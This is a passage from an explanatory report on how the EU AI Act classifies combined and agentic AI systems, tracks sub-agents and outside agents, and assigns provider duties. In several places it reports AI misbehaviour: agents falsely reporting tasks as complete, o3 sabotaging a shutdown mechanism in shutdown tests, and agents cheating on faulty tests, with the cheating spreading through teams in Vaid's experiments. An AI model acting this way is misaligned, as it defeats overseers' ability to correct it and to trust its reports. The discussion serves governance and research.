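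A part without an owner is another warning sign. The officer can ask who would switch off each part tonight if it started rejecting everyone. If the employer and the vendor each name the other, the entry is wrong even though it is filled in. Invoices and access keys can reveal similar gaps. Someone may be paying for a service that is not on the list, or a key may still work after the person who requested it has left. If the screener's rankings shift in a week when no listed supplier reports an update, an unlisted model or data source may have changed.

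The officer should not rely on an agent's own account of what it did. Nannini and colleagues cite research in which agents reported completing tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise. The check has to use records that the agent does not write. Those records may also serve as evidence if someone is later harmed.

Some agents can act in too many ways for anyone to list them all. If an agent can choose among *k* tools at each of *n* steps, it can use them in up to *k*^*n* sequences. With 10 tools and five steps, that is 100,000 sequences, far more than anyone would examine by hand. But the list of tools is short, and the officer can record what each tool can do.

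Even that fails when the agent can find new tools while it runs. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with suppliers of its tools and components, but the provider can hardly have one with a company the agent has just found. Nannini and colleagues report that neither the draft standards nor published guidance solves this problem.

It is sensible for a hiring platform to restrict the agent to an approved list of tools and to enforce the restriction outside the model. A tool that the agent uses only occasionally still needs a row in the list of parts. An old draft of NIST guidance called such a part a "dynamic subsystem", meaning one that is not continually present while the system runs.

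## Deciding whether the parts form one AI system under the EU AI Act

After listing the parts, the compliance officer decides which of them the AI Act treats as one system. The Act's definition of an AI system is little help here because it only separates AI from other software. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, published on 19 May 2026, contain a more useful rule, under which parts that jointly influence a decision about a person would share one classification. The rule has a good purpose, but it is hard to tell where it stops applying, even in ordinary cases.

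### What the definition leaves open

The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition in Article 3(1) into seven elements, and the officer can check the recruitment platform against each one.

An AI system must be machine-based. The Commission says this covers both hardware and software, from processors and networking units to operating systems and applications. Taken literally, that includes the servers that run the whole platform and the network that connects them, so the requirement doesn't help the officer decide where the system ends.

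The system must also have some independence from people. A screener that turns an application into a score meets this condition because nobody specifies the score by hand, and the platform containing the screener meets it for the same reason. Adaptiveness, the ability to change behaviour by learning during use, is optional under the Act, so lacking it does not exclude a system.

An AI system needs explicit or implicit objectives, which the Commission distinguishes from the system's intended purpose. Objectives are internal to the system, while the purpose concerns how it is used in its surroundings. For example, the assistant's objective might be to write accurate notes, and its purpose to help recruiters choose among candidates. Both a single module and a whole platform can have objectives and an intended purpose.

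The inference requirement narrows the definition more. A system must infer from its input how to produce outputs, which excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The Commission also excludes some very simple statistical tools. A dashboard that averages candidates' star ratings would not be an AI system, but one that uses a language model to detect frustration in their comments probably would be. In the hospital, a bed planner that always predicts the average length of stay would also fall outside the definition.

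Lawyers have found this line hard to apply. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) points out that the Commission seems to exclude systems with basic rules and include systems with complex ones, even if people wrote all the rules. This difficulty affects which parts are AI systems on their own, but it matters less for the boundary, because a part that is not an AI system can still belong to one. Suppose the vendor's software discards every application with a career gap of more than a year before the screener ranks the rest. A person wrote that rule, so the filter alone is not an AI system. But an assessment of the screener that ignored the filter would miss the platform's most harmful effect on people with career gaps.

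An AI system's outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. In the Commission's hiring example, a suggested candidate is a recommendation if people evaluate it and a decision if software applies it automatically. Someone who examines only the screener therefore can't tell which it produces, because that depends on whether its low scores go to a recruiter or straight to the program that sends rejection emails.

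Finally, the outputs must be able to influence physical or virtual surroundings, which in the Commission's view include data flows and other software. The definition fits whether the screener and the assistant are two systems, with the assistant as part of the screener's surroundings, or one system, with the recruiter as part of its surroundings.

Four modules can be grouped in 15 ways, from one group of four to four groups of one. If each module infers something, every group in all 15 arrangements meets the Act's definition of an AI system.

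Under Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The assistant is therefore a system because it includes a window for the recruiter, while its underlying language model is a component. A plug-in, a calendar connection and a feed of the screener's scores are also further components, but the recital sets no upper limit on what one system can include. The Commission's 2025 guidelines don't fill this gap, because they leave the difference between models and systems out of scope.

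### The draft rule on combined systems

The draft rule restricts an exemption, so the exemption has to come first. Annex III of the AI Act lists uses that make a system high-risk, including filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system with a listed use if the system is intended for at least one of these tasks:

- performing a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories
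- improving the result of work that a person has already finished, such as polishing a drafted text
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files

The provider makes this judgement itself, documents it and registers the system in an EU database. A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as reliability or likely performance at work.

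A vendor could try to exploit the exemption by splitting a product, such as the résumé screener, into three programs. One extracts each applicant's skills and employment dates, another marks which skills match the job description, and a third sorts the applications by number of matches. The vendor could say that each program performs a narrow procedural task, although together they rank the applicants.

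Under paragraph 75 of the European Commission's draft, several AI systems count as a single system for high-risk classification if they form part of a more complex system and their combined purpose or joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision". The combined system is high-risk if it serves a use listed in Annex III. A module in that system loses any exemption it would have had alone if the whole system influences key aspects of the decision. The same applies to agents that coordinate through linked actions, if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

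Either a common purpose or joint outputs can be enough to make several modules one AI system. Modules that vendors sell for quite different purposes may therefore form one system when a customer uses them together. Having a recruiter approve the final result does not avoid high-risk status, because the Commission treats human oversight as a duty that follows from that status.

Under paragraph 76, a procedural or preparatory function linked to a high-risk system can keep its exemption if it is "genuinely separable" and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of an individual case. A component falls outside the high-risk rules altogether if it is genuinely separable, goes into service independently and contributes nothing to the high-risk purpose. Providers must still document and register an exempt system, but not a component that falls outside the rules.

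Paragraph 90 restates the rule more strictly. It denies the exemption to any system that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without requiring that the parts influence a decision or serve a high-risk purpose. Taken literally, it would remove the exemption from a program that only books interviews because the program works with other agents. The Commission probably didn't intend this. Paragraph 90 cites paragraph 72, which explains how a provider determines whether a system is meant to evaluate natural persons, but almost certainly should cite paragraph 75, which contains the missing condition. The final version should correct both the reference and the wording.

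The rule covers only how to classify the combination. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on which company must then fulfil the duties.

### The recruitment platform under the draft rule

The draft contains many recruitment examples, so the officer can compare most of the platform with something the Commission has already classified.

| Module | Likely class on its own | Likely class within the platform |
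|---|---|---|
| Résumé screener | High-risk, because it filters applications | High-risk |
| Video module | High-risk, because it evaluates candidates | High-risk |
| Assistant | Not high-risk if it only writes up the recruiter's own observations | High-risk while it uses the other modules' results |
| Sentiment dashboard | Not high-risk | Not high-risk if it shows only overall trends |

The screener resembles the Commission's example of a matching tool that gives applicants scores or labels such as "high fit" and "low fit". Such a tool is high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decision. The screener also uses personal data to evaluate people, which looks like profiling and would by itself rule out the exemption.

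The video module resembles another example, software that scores applicants' spoken answers. If the module also inferred emotions from candidates' faces, the Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace would probably apply. The employer could not then use that function, wherever the officer drew the system's boundary.

The rule makes the most difference for the assistant, which drafts notes for the recruiter using data from the screener and the video module. The recruiter sees those modules' outputs through the notes, so all three modules jointly influence who gets the job. Under paragraph 75 they are one high-risk system, even though three organisations supply them. If the assistant only tidied notes that the recruiter had already written, the employer could argue that it improves finished human work.

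The employer could change this by cutting off the assistant's access to the scores and evaluations. The recruiter would see the same window, but there would be a much stronger case for treating the assistant as separable. The assistant would still have to avoid assessing candidates itself. The Commission counts qualitative assessments of a candidate as evaluation, so an assistant that adds "strong communicator" to the notes unprompted may be high-risk even if it has no connection to the other modules.

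The dashboard resembles software that monitors an employer's reputation from anonymised comments, which the Commission leaves outside the recruitment category. Both summarise how people feel about an employer, and neither ranks anyone. The dashboard's output influences no individual decision, so its place inside the vendor's platform would be a poor reason to include it, although a strict reader could say that it did not go into service independently. The answer would change if the dashboard showed recruiters which candidates had complained before the recruiters chose whom to hire.

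Whether a function such as interview scheduling is exempt can depend on the system it is part of. The Commission lists a stand-alone scheduling tool as exempt because its task is purely logistical. In the example from Nannini and colleagues, the agent that books the interviews also ranks the CVs, so its provider cannot exempt it on the basis of its calendar function. The provider might be able to exempt the scheduler by making it a separate tool that receives only names and available times.

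### How much influence is material

Law firms have generally described the rule as a safeguard against evasion. Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines* explains that it prevents providers from strategically designing systems to escape the high-risk rules. In a Pinsent Masons article, the lawyer Horion welcomes the rule as a helpful signal now that agentic systems are becoming more common.

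The law already offers some protection against the vendor with three programs. Under the draft, ranking never counts as a narrow procedural task, so the vendor could not exempt the sorting program. Authorities can also reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. But without a rule on combinations, an authority would have to examine each program separately. A stronger reason for the rule than evasion alone is that programs can cause harm through their interaction, whether or not the vendor meant to evade anything. For example, if the extraction program drops part-time jobs and the matching program then treats the missing years as missing skills, parents who worked part-time would rank lower.

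It is hard to know where to stop counting parts as one system. In *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026), BSA, the software industry's trade association, calls several standards in paragraph 76 unworkable. It singles out the condition that a component be "genuinely separable", and argues that material influence "lacks a reliable boundary point" and could extend to an entire business process. BSA has an interest in a narrow rule, and its main complaint is about the burden on upstream suppliers, but its criticism of the wording is largely right.

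"Genuinely separable" could mean that a part still works when disconnected, that customers can buy it separately, or that it exchanges no relevant data with the other parts. The assistant seems separable in the first two senses because it is a plug-in that the employer built and can remove. But it does exchange relevant data with the other parts, and the third sense is the one that matters to applicants.

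A program that extracts information from CVs is hard to classify if it passes that information to the screener. The Commission lists a CV extraction program as exempt if it organises the information in a database for recruiters to search, and explains that preparatory tasks add structure to the inputs of a later assessment. Under paragraph 76, however, a function loses the exemption if it structures outputs with a material influence on an individual case. The extracted information is both the program's output and the screener's input, so both descriptions fit, and the officer could defend treating the program as exempt or as not exempt.

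Material influence has a somewhat clearer meaning. Under recital 53, a system does not materially influence a decision if it has no impact on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of that decision. The Commission's examples suggest that the kind of output also matters. Software that checks an applicant's professional licence against an official register is exempt because it reports a fact, "confirmed" or "not confirmed", and staff follow up any problem. But for a lawyer applying for a legal post, a false "not confirmed" could matter more than a few points on a suitability score. The draft seems to give at least as much weight to whether the output is a fact or an evaluation as to the size of its effect.

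An employer could try to measure the assistant's influence directly by having one group of recruiters decide on 1,000 past applications with its notes and a comparable group decide on the same applications without them. If the groups differed on 200 more applications than ordinary disagreement between recruiters would explain, the influence would be hard to deny. If they differed on only two more, it would be unclear whether the influence was enough, because the Commission gives no threshold.

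Such a test can also mislead when the parts repeat the same information. If the notes repeat the screener's low score, removing only the notes or only the score may change nothing, because recruiters still see the score either way. Each part then seems harmless, although removing both would change many decisions. The employer would have to remove the parts together as well as separately, which is a good argument for the Commission's focus on joint outputs.

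### What the rule for assembled machines could add

EU machinery law has dealt with a similar problem for much longer. A factory line may contain a robot, a press and a conveyor from three manufacturers. The law treats them as one machine if they are arranged and controlled to work as an integral whole toward the same end. The Machinery Regulation of 2023, which replaces the older Machinery Directive in January 2027, keeps this rule.

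In a 2011 interpretation paper, Germany's labour ministry turned the directive's version into a two-part test. The machines must have a production link, meaning they stand in a connected arrangement, work towards a common result and share a control system. They must also have a safety link, meaning an event at one machine can create a danger at another, so the protective measures have to cover both. If a simple guard where the machines meet is enough to deal with the danger, they remain separate machines.

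The safety link would be a better test than "genuinely separable" because the officer can check whether a fault in one module can harm an applicant through another, and whether a simple barrier between them would prevent it. An unfairly low score from the screener can reach the recruiter again through the assistant's notes. If the employer stops this by withholding the scores from the assistant, the two modules can remain separate. An error in the dashboard's summary doesn't make any other module treat an applicant worse, so the dashboard stays outside the system even though it comes with the platform.

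The production link is less suitable. The hospital's four systems come from different vendors, and nothing in the example suggests that they share a controller. The German test would therefore still count them as four systems, even though a wrong estimate of surgical risk could lead to a wrong anaesthetic dose. A recruitment vendor could also avoid the test by removing the common controller and letting the modules pass data directly to each other. A regulator who borrowed from machinery law should keep the safety link and drop the common control requirement.

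Even then, the test would supply only part of the missing limit. It would help to settle whether modules are separable, but not how much influence is material. Engineers can often show that a press may close on someone's hand, but a biased score only makes a rejection more likely, and someone still has to decide how large an increase in likelihood is too much.

### When the duties start

The start date for recruitment software, 2 December 2027, also applies to the other uses in Annex III. For AI in products covered by the EU's product safety laws, such as medical devices, the high-risk duties apply from 2 August 2028. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the regulation with the new dates came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline. The delay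 was partly due to a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament, the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026.

The hospital may therefore have to meet more than one deadline. An anaesthetic adviser that is a medical device and needs an outside assessment under product safety law has until August 2028, while a system with an Annex III use has to comply eight months earlier. The draft rule on combined systems may not help the hospital much, because it restricts an Annex III exemption that is not available for systems that are high-risk under product safety law.

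By early December 2026 the European Commission had not issued the final guidelines. Its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a summary page for companies, still describes them as a draft and gives 23 July 2026 as the end of the consultation. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from a software vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of the year. The disputed paragraphs could still change before any recruitment company has to comply with the high-risk rules.

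If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, its provider and deployers have to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the 2026 amendments clarify who benefits from this grace period. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

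Where the officer draws the boundary can also affect the grace period. Suppose the vendor sells the screener in November 2027 and the employer connects the assistant in March 2028. The screener may keep its grace period if the officer counts two systems. If the officer instead follows the draft rule and counts one, the employer would struggle to claim the grace period, because the combined system did not exist when the duties began. The Commission restates the grace period in the draft but does not explain how it applies to such combinations. An employer that wants to rely on it should keep a dated record of which modules were in use before 2 December 2027 and what data passed between them.

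## Deciding whether outside agents and temporary sub-agents belong to the system

A dated record of modules has no entry for agents that join while the platform is running. Suppose the employer has given its assistant the ability to start copies of itself and to call outside agents, and three additions follow:

- After a day of sixty interviews, the assistant starts ten copies of itself to draft the notes in parallel. Each copy shuts down when it finishes its share.
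- The assistant sends the names of five finalists to a background-check agent, which another company runs under a contract with the employer.
- One finalist has a degree from a university that the assistant does not recognise. The assistant finds an agent on the web that offers to verify foreign degrees, asks about the candidate and receives the answer "not verified". Nobody at the employer has heard of this agent or its operator.

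The compliance officer could ask four things about each addition.

| Test | Temporary copy | Background-check agent | Unknown web agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who started it? | The employer's assistant | The other company | Someone unknown |
| Who can stop it? | The employer | The other company; the employer can only stop using it | Its operator; the employer can only block it |
| Whose goal does it serve? | The employer's | The employer's and its own company's | Unknown |
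| Does a contract cover it? | The agreements for the assistant probably do | Yes | No |

The copies belong to the system on every test, even though they last only a few minutes. A copy with permission to email candidates is a different part of the system and may need its own assessment, while one with the same model, instructions, tools and data as the assistant raises few new issues.

The tests disagree about the background-check agent, and each has a weakness. The test of who started an agent is easy to get around, because the employer could have a partner start the copies. The contract test would leave out the web agent, the one agent that nobody has checked. The goal test depends on goals that are hard to observe, and an outside agent can serve two at once. The web agent, for example, might verify degrees honestly and also collect candidates' data for resale.

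The ability to stop an agent is a better sign of control, but relying on it can reward carelessness. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt's warning about a similar problem in agency law. If an operator's liability depends on how much it controls an AI agent, it can reduce that liability by not controlling the agent. The officer should therefore ask whether the employer kept the ability to stop an agent and, if not, whether it reasonably could have.

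A workable test is to count an agent as part of the employer's system if the employer or its software started it and the employer can stop it, or should have been able to. This test excludes the background-check agent and the web agent, but the assistant's assessment should still cover what the assistant sends them, what it gets back and how the recruiter uses the answer. The draft EU rule on combined systems may go further and include the background-check agent itself, because its report influences the hiring decision. The employer should block the web agent or have a person confirm its answer with the university.

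### Identifying the agent that acted

These tests work only if someone can tell which agent did what. In the home-network story from Arbel and colleagues, the routing was approved by a supposed build of Claude that nobody claims as their own. A build number shows, at best, which release the agent came from. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) makes the same point about a model hash, a short code computed from the model, which can identify agents of the same release but can't distinguish individual instances. An impostor can also copy an agent's name.

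In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose identifiers for individual instances. An instance is roughly one chat session, with one initial user and one history. Its identifier would have two parts, one shared by all instances of the system and one unique to the instance. The identifier could also include safety documents, records of past incidents and links to related instances. The assistant's ten copies would share the first part, differ in the second and link to the assistant as their "ancestor".

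If software combines several instances into a composite, the composite gets a new identifier with links to its members, since each member can also keep running separately. Such a scheme can record both ten agents and the composite they form. This preserves the evidence for either count but doesn't determine which count the law should use.

In one example from Chan and colleagues, a user's agent creates sub-agents through several AI providers and has them make scam calls. The telephone company logs each sub-agent's identifier, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The researchers concede that the police might also find both by tracing internet addresses, but more slowly.

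A user can break the chain by pasting one instance's inputs into a new one, and people who run their own agents have no provider to issue identifiers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that someone could steal an identifier. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to treat an identifier as conclusive. A weaker kind of identifier, described in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), shows only that some agent was involved, which would not help the officer find whoever runs the degree checker. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged it too early to say whether identity schemes would work at scale.

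Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments in which agents without identifiers can still use services. An employer can reasonably be stricter when a background-check agent's reply could lose someone a job. The employer could require the background-check company to identify each agent instance and keep its logs, and could refuse replies from agents that don't identify any person or company.

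### Treating an agent and its copies as a collection

Blycha and colleagues would group agents by the authority they act under. An agent forms a "collection" with the agents it creates, including both copies and sub-agents with other functions, and one legal person is responsible for the collection. The assistant and its ten copies would be one collection, and the employer would be responsible for it. The background-check agent would belong to another company's collection.

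The proposal borrows from the law on human agents, who generally may not delegate their work without the principal's permission, because the principal chose to rely on their judgement. An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, so the rule does not apply to it. But Blycha and colleagues argue that the reason for the rule may be even stronger for AI agents, since software can create sub-agents faster than anyone can review them.

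One proposal is to set limits in advance in a machine-readable policy. The policy would state how many copies an agent may start, how many levels deep they may go, which models and computers they may use, and their spending limit and expiry date. Software would check each new copy against the policy and register it before it acts. No copy could have wider permissions than its creator, and revoking the creator's credential would also revoke those of all its copies. If a copy asked for human approval, its creator could not approve the request.

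This works well for the assistant's copies because the employer controls how they start. It works less well for an unregistered copy. Other organisations can refuse to deal with that copy, and contracts can make the responsible person liable for it. But Blycha and colleagues accept that their scheme can't prevent someone from running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on outside hardware. Contracts also don't bind a rejected applicant who never signed them, and the paper leaves open how a recorded mandate affects liability to third parties. A court should not let an employer escape responsibility for a copy merely because the assistant failed to register it.

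### Thin and thick identity

Identifiers and collections both help with thin identity, the link between an agent's act and a human or company. Arbel and colleagues compare it to the rules requiring banks to know their customers. Part of the difficulty is missing information, but people who use agents also have a reason to make them hard to trace, because they risk liability. In one version of the home-network story, a malicious user sets a GPT-7 instance to building a botnet, a network of hijacked devices. It starts fifteen small Qwen agents, which lay a trap for an innocent Claude, and the log then points to the wrong agent.

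To penalise agents themselves, the law would need thick identity, which requires units with stable, coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues argue that such penalties will be necessary because owners cannot watch everything. If a Walmart employee attacks someone, the law may hold Walmart liable, but it also punishes the employee, who could have prevented the attack most easily.

They explain the need for accurate units with twins, Anna and Betty. Whichever twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not change Betty's behaviour. If instead each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the punishment while Betty carries on, so the law has to punish both. The twins should count as two agents in the first case and one in the second. If the assistant's ten copies all pursued one shared goal, shutting down one would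 not deter them either.

It is hard to tell which case applies. Arbel and colleagues point out that two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals, and that agents from different developers can pursue the same goal. They also cite shutdown tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted did so more often when told in the prompt that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. But the models may also have been reacting to a dramatic prompt, so the result is weak evidence about where one agent ends.

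### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp". Humans would own it, with their names on public record, and AI agents would run it. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued.

Each A-corp would have a secret digital key. The AI manager holding the key could issue tokens with narrower powers, and a public registry would let others check the tokens. In the home-network example, one copy of Claude may inspect the settings but not change them, while another may spend up to $100. Anything an agent does with the A-corp's credentials would count as the A-corp's act, even if a sub-agent exceeded its instructions.

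The owners would normally risk only what they had invested, with the same exceptions that already apply to companies. Arbel and colleagues expect registration to eventually become mandatory for agents that act in public, because voluntary checks do not help people who never chose to deal with an agent. Many job applicants are in roughly that position.

If the employer ran its assistant through an A-corp, the ten copies would carry that A-corp's tokens, and the background-check agent would carry tokens from another A-corp. The employer could refuse a web agent that had no tokens. All of this is thin identity, which requires only the named owner, the keys and the registry.

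### Whether scarce resources produce coherent units

Arbel and colleagues' claim about thick identity is more ambitious. They conclude that the A-corps that survived would be coherent units, and that nobody outside would need to work out their goals. Agents need money and computing power to achieve anything, and A-corps would hold both. A keyholder that shared control with an agent pursuing other goals could lose these resources, so it would give broad powers only to agents that shared its goals. Suppose one Claude instance holds the key and has to book a flight to Istanbul, while another has to book a flight to Copenhagen. The first might let the second compare taxi prices but not buy tickets. A-corps that misjudged their agents would run out of money and disappear.

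Agents do need resources, but the later steps of the argument are less certain. An agent has a reason to save only if it plans beyond its present task, so a copy that exists to write six sets of notes may have none. The keyholder must also judge other agents' goals, which Arbel and colleagues admit it may be unable to do.

They rely on selection to correct such mistakes. But selection favours A-corps that stay solvent, and an A-corp can stay solvent even when its agents work against each other, if it earns more than they waste, as many human companies do. Survival also depends on the owner, who can refill the account of a badly run A-corp or, as conceded in a footnote to the paper, take all the money out of a good one and close it.

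Even a perfectly coherent A-corp might not respond to liability as hoped. Suppose it has $10,000 and can gain $5,000 from a shortcut that has a 10% chance of causing $1 million in harm. The expected harm is $100,000. If the harm occurs, the A-corp can lose only its $10,000 and the gain, so its expected loss is

0.1 × $15,000 = $1,500,

which is less than the $5,000 it gains. A coherent agent would take the shortcut. Minimum capital or compulsory insurance could change the calculation, and Arbel and colleagues are open to unlimited liability for owners if experience calls for it. These measures would do more to deter the shortcut than coherence would.

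Agents with one shared goal could also split up among ten A-corps and let one take the blame, as Anna does for Betty. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each A-corp to discourage this, and they note that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries. But they also describe people hiding behind subsidiaries of subsidiaries. Although they promise to answer the objections about switching identities and catastrophic one-off harms, their chapter on objections has no section on either.

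### Keeping responsibility with people and companies

That chapter does answer three other objections:

- To the charge that they treat software as human, Arbel and colleagues reply that they assume only goal-directed behaviour, not feelings.
- An agent might behave well until it is powerful enough to stop. They reply that the law can seize registered assets, and that other A-corps would have an interest in resisting it.
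- A-corps might accumulate so much wealth that humans lose power. They reply that governments could tax and regulate them. This assumes that humans keep enough political power to do so, which is what the objection doubts.

*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a summary by the same three scholars on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that Argentina's government sent Congress a bill on 29 May 2026 to create "Automated Companies" run by AI agents. Such a company would put "Automatizada" in its name and be liable with its assets for harm its agents cause. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial and political systems. Arbel and colleagues reply that agents are entering those systems anyway and that registration would restrain them. They criticise the bill for leaving out the registry, the keys and the disclosure of owners,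 without which a victim may not find the right company to sue.

Other scholars would keep responsibility with people and existing companies. Jack Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues cite, sees the key question as how to divide rights and duties among human beings. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) reports a warning from Bryson, Diamantis and Grant that AI personhood could become a "legal black hole", which absorbs human responsibility but cannot be punished. Arbel and colleagues answer that penalising an owner who could not have prevented the harm deters nothing. But the owner chose to use the agent and decided what it could do, and liability is also meant to compensate the victim.

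Mukherjee and Chang offer a way to trace responsibility without a new entity. In their example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot starts several ScraperBots, which copy protected material on a large scale. The user never asked for that, the developer can point to the tool's lawful uses, and nobody can sue the bots. Under "operational agency", a court would examine three features of the software as evidence of human fault:

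- its goals, as evidence of what people intended
- its ability to predict outcomes, as evidence of what they could foresee
- its safeguards, as evidence of how much care they took

A graph would then connect the software to the people and companies that shaped it.

Under a formula from American negligence law, a company breaches its duty of care by omitting a precaution if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose an employer could block unknown agents for $2,000 a year, and calling them carries a 5% yearly chance of a $100,000 loss. The expected loss is $5,000 a year, more than the cost of blocking them, so the employer should have done so.

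With this method, a court could hold the employer responsible for relying on the web agent without deciding whether that agent belonged to the system. The foresight test could be too broad, though. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that developers who train a model on data reflecting a risk cannot later claim ignorance of it. A large language model's training data mention almost every risk, so nearly any harm could become foreseeable. The method also applies only after harm has occurred, so it cannot replace the officer's assessment beforehand, and the claimant still has to prove causation separately.

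### Testing agents alone and together

That assessment may go wrong if the officer tests each agent separately. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six commercial models, fixing the design and analysis of each in advance. The total includes each agent once for every round it took part in.

The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Their instructions were not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input. Agents in teams could read their teammates' earlier code, which an automatic checker usually marked as accepted or rejected.

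These results come from the model used in most of the experiments, gpt-5.6-luna:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Seeing only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| Seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| Seeing a cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Live teammates wrote the record behind the 94% figure, so those agents may have differed in other ways too. Vaid therefore also planted records and varied only the number of accepted cheats. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96%. The 44% starting rate was probably so high because a sentence in the instructions told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

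Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Agents saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Among agents that went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32% respectively. What the assistant passes on to its temporary copies may therefore matter as much as which model they run on.

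An officer who tests one copy alone could therefore miss how ten copies behave when they share a record. The test should include that record, realistic replies from outside agents, and some bad work to see whether it spreads. Vaid's figures do not predict how often bad work would spread in recruitment, because every task was a programming problem with a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

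The experiments also cannot show where to draw a legal boundary. They measured influence between agents, but one researcher ran all the agents and never varied who owned them or under whose authority they acted. If influence alone made agents one system, the unknown degree checker would become part of the recruitment platform as soon as the assistant read its answer, and so would any web page that changed what the assistant did.

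## Deciding which company carries the oversight duties

Once the compliance officer has drawn the system's boundary, the next step is to establish which company is responsible for it. The AI Act divides the duties for a high-risk system between its provider and its deployer, and the provider's share is much heavier. The provider has to assess and document the system's risks, design it so that people can supervise it, and check it against the Act's requirements before supplying it (a conformity assessment). The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs it controls.

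The provider is usually easy to identify because its name is on the product. But Article 25 of the Act can give the role to a different company after the first one has sold the system. The amendments of July 2026 changed parts of this article, and the current wording is in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, on the European Commission's help site for companies.

### How another company becomes the provider

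A company that puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market becomes that system's provider. If the employer renamed the résumé screener "TalentCheck" and presented it as its own product, it would take on the vendor's duties even if it hadn't changed the software. The two companies can agree by contract that the vendor keeps the duties. Article 25 mentions such agreements only for rebranding, so a contract probably can't return the provider role to the vendor when a company becomes the provider in another way.

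A company also becomes the provider if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. For example, a retailer might buy a chatbot to answer customers' questions and later use it to score job applicants. The retailer would then become the provider even if it had not changed the software. Substantially modifying a system that is already high-risk has the same effect.

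Product manufacturers have their own rule. The hospital's anaesthetic adviser sits inside an anaesthesia workstation. Suppose the adviser is a high-risk safety component and the workstation is covered by one of the product safety laws to which the rule applies. The workstation's manufacturer is then the adviser's provider if it sells the two together under its own name or adds the adviser later under its own name, even if a small software company wrote the adviser.

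### What the first provider still owes

When another company takes over by rebranding, repurposing or modifying a system, the first provider is no longer the provider "of that specific AI system". It remains the provider of the copies it sells to everyone else. It also has to cooperate closely with the new provider. In June 2026 Schnurr still described the extent of this duty as undetermined, but the amended article is more specific. Where the new provider needs them to comply, the first provider must supply:

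- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and ways in which the system fails
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The first provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. The meaning of "clearly" is uncertain, and Schnurr asks where the restriction has to appear and whether the provider must back it with technical safeguards. A customer that ignores the restriction still becomes the provider, but has no right under this rule to the first provider's help. An employer should therefore look for such a restriction before it builds anything.

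The first provider may not know that it has lost the role. Schnurr points out that the Act does not appear to require the new provider to notify the first.

### Agreements with suppliers

The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with each third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The July amendments added AI models to this list. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply.

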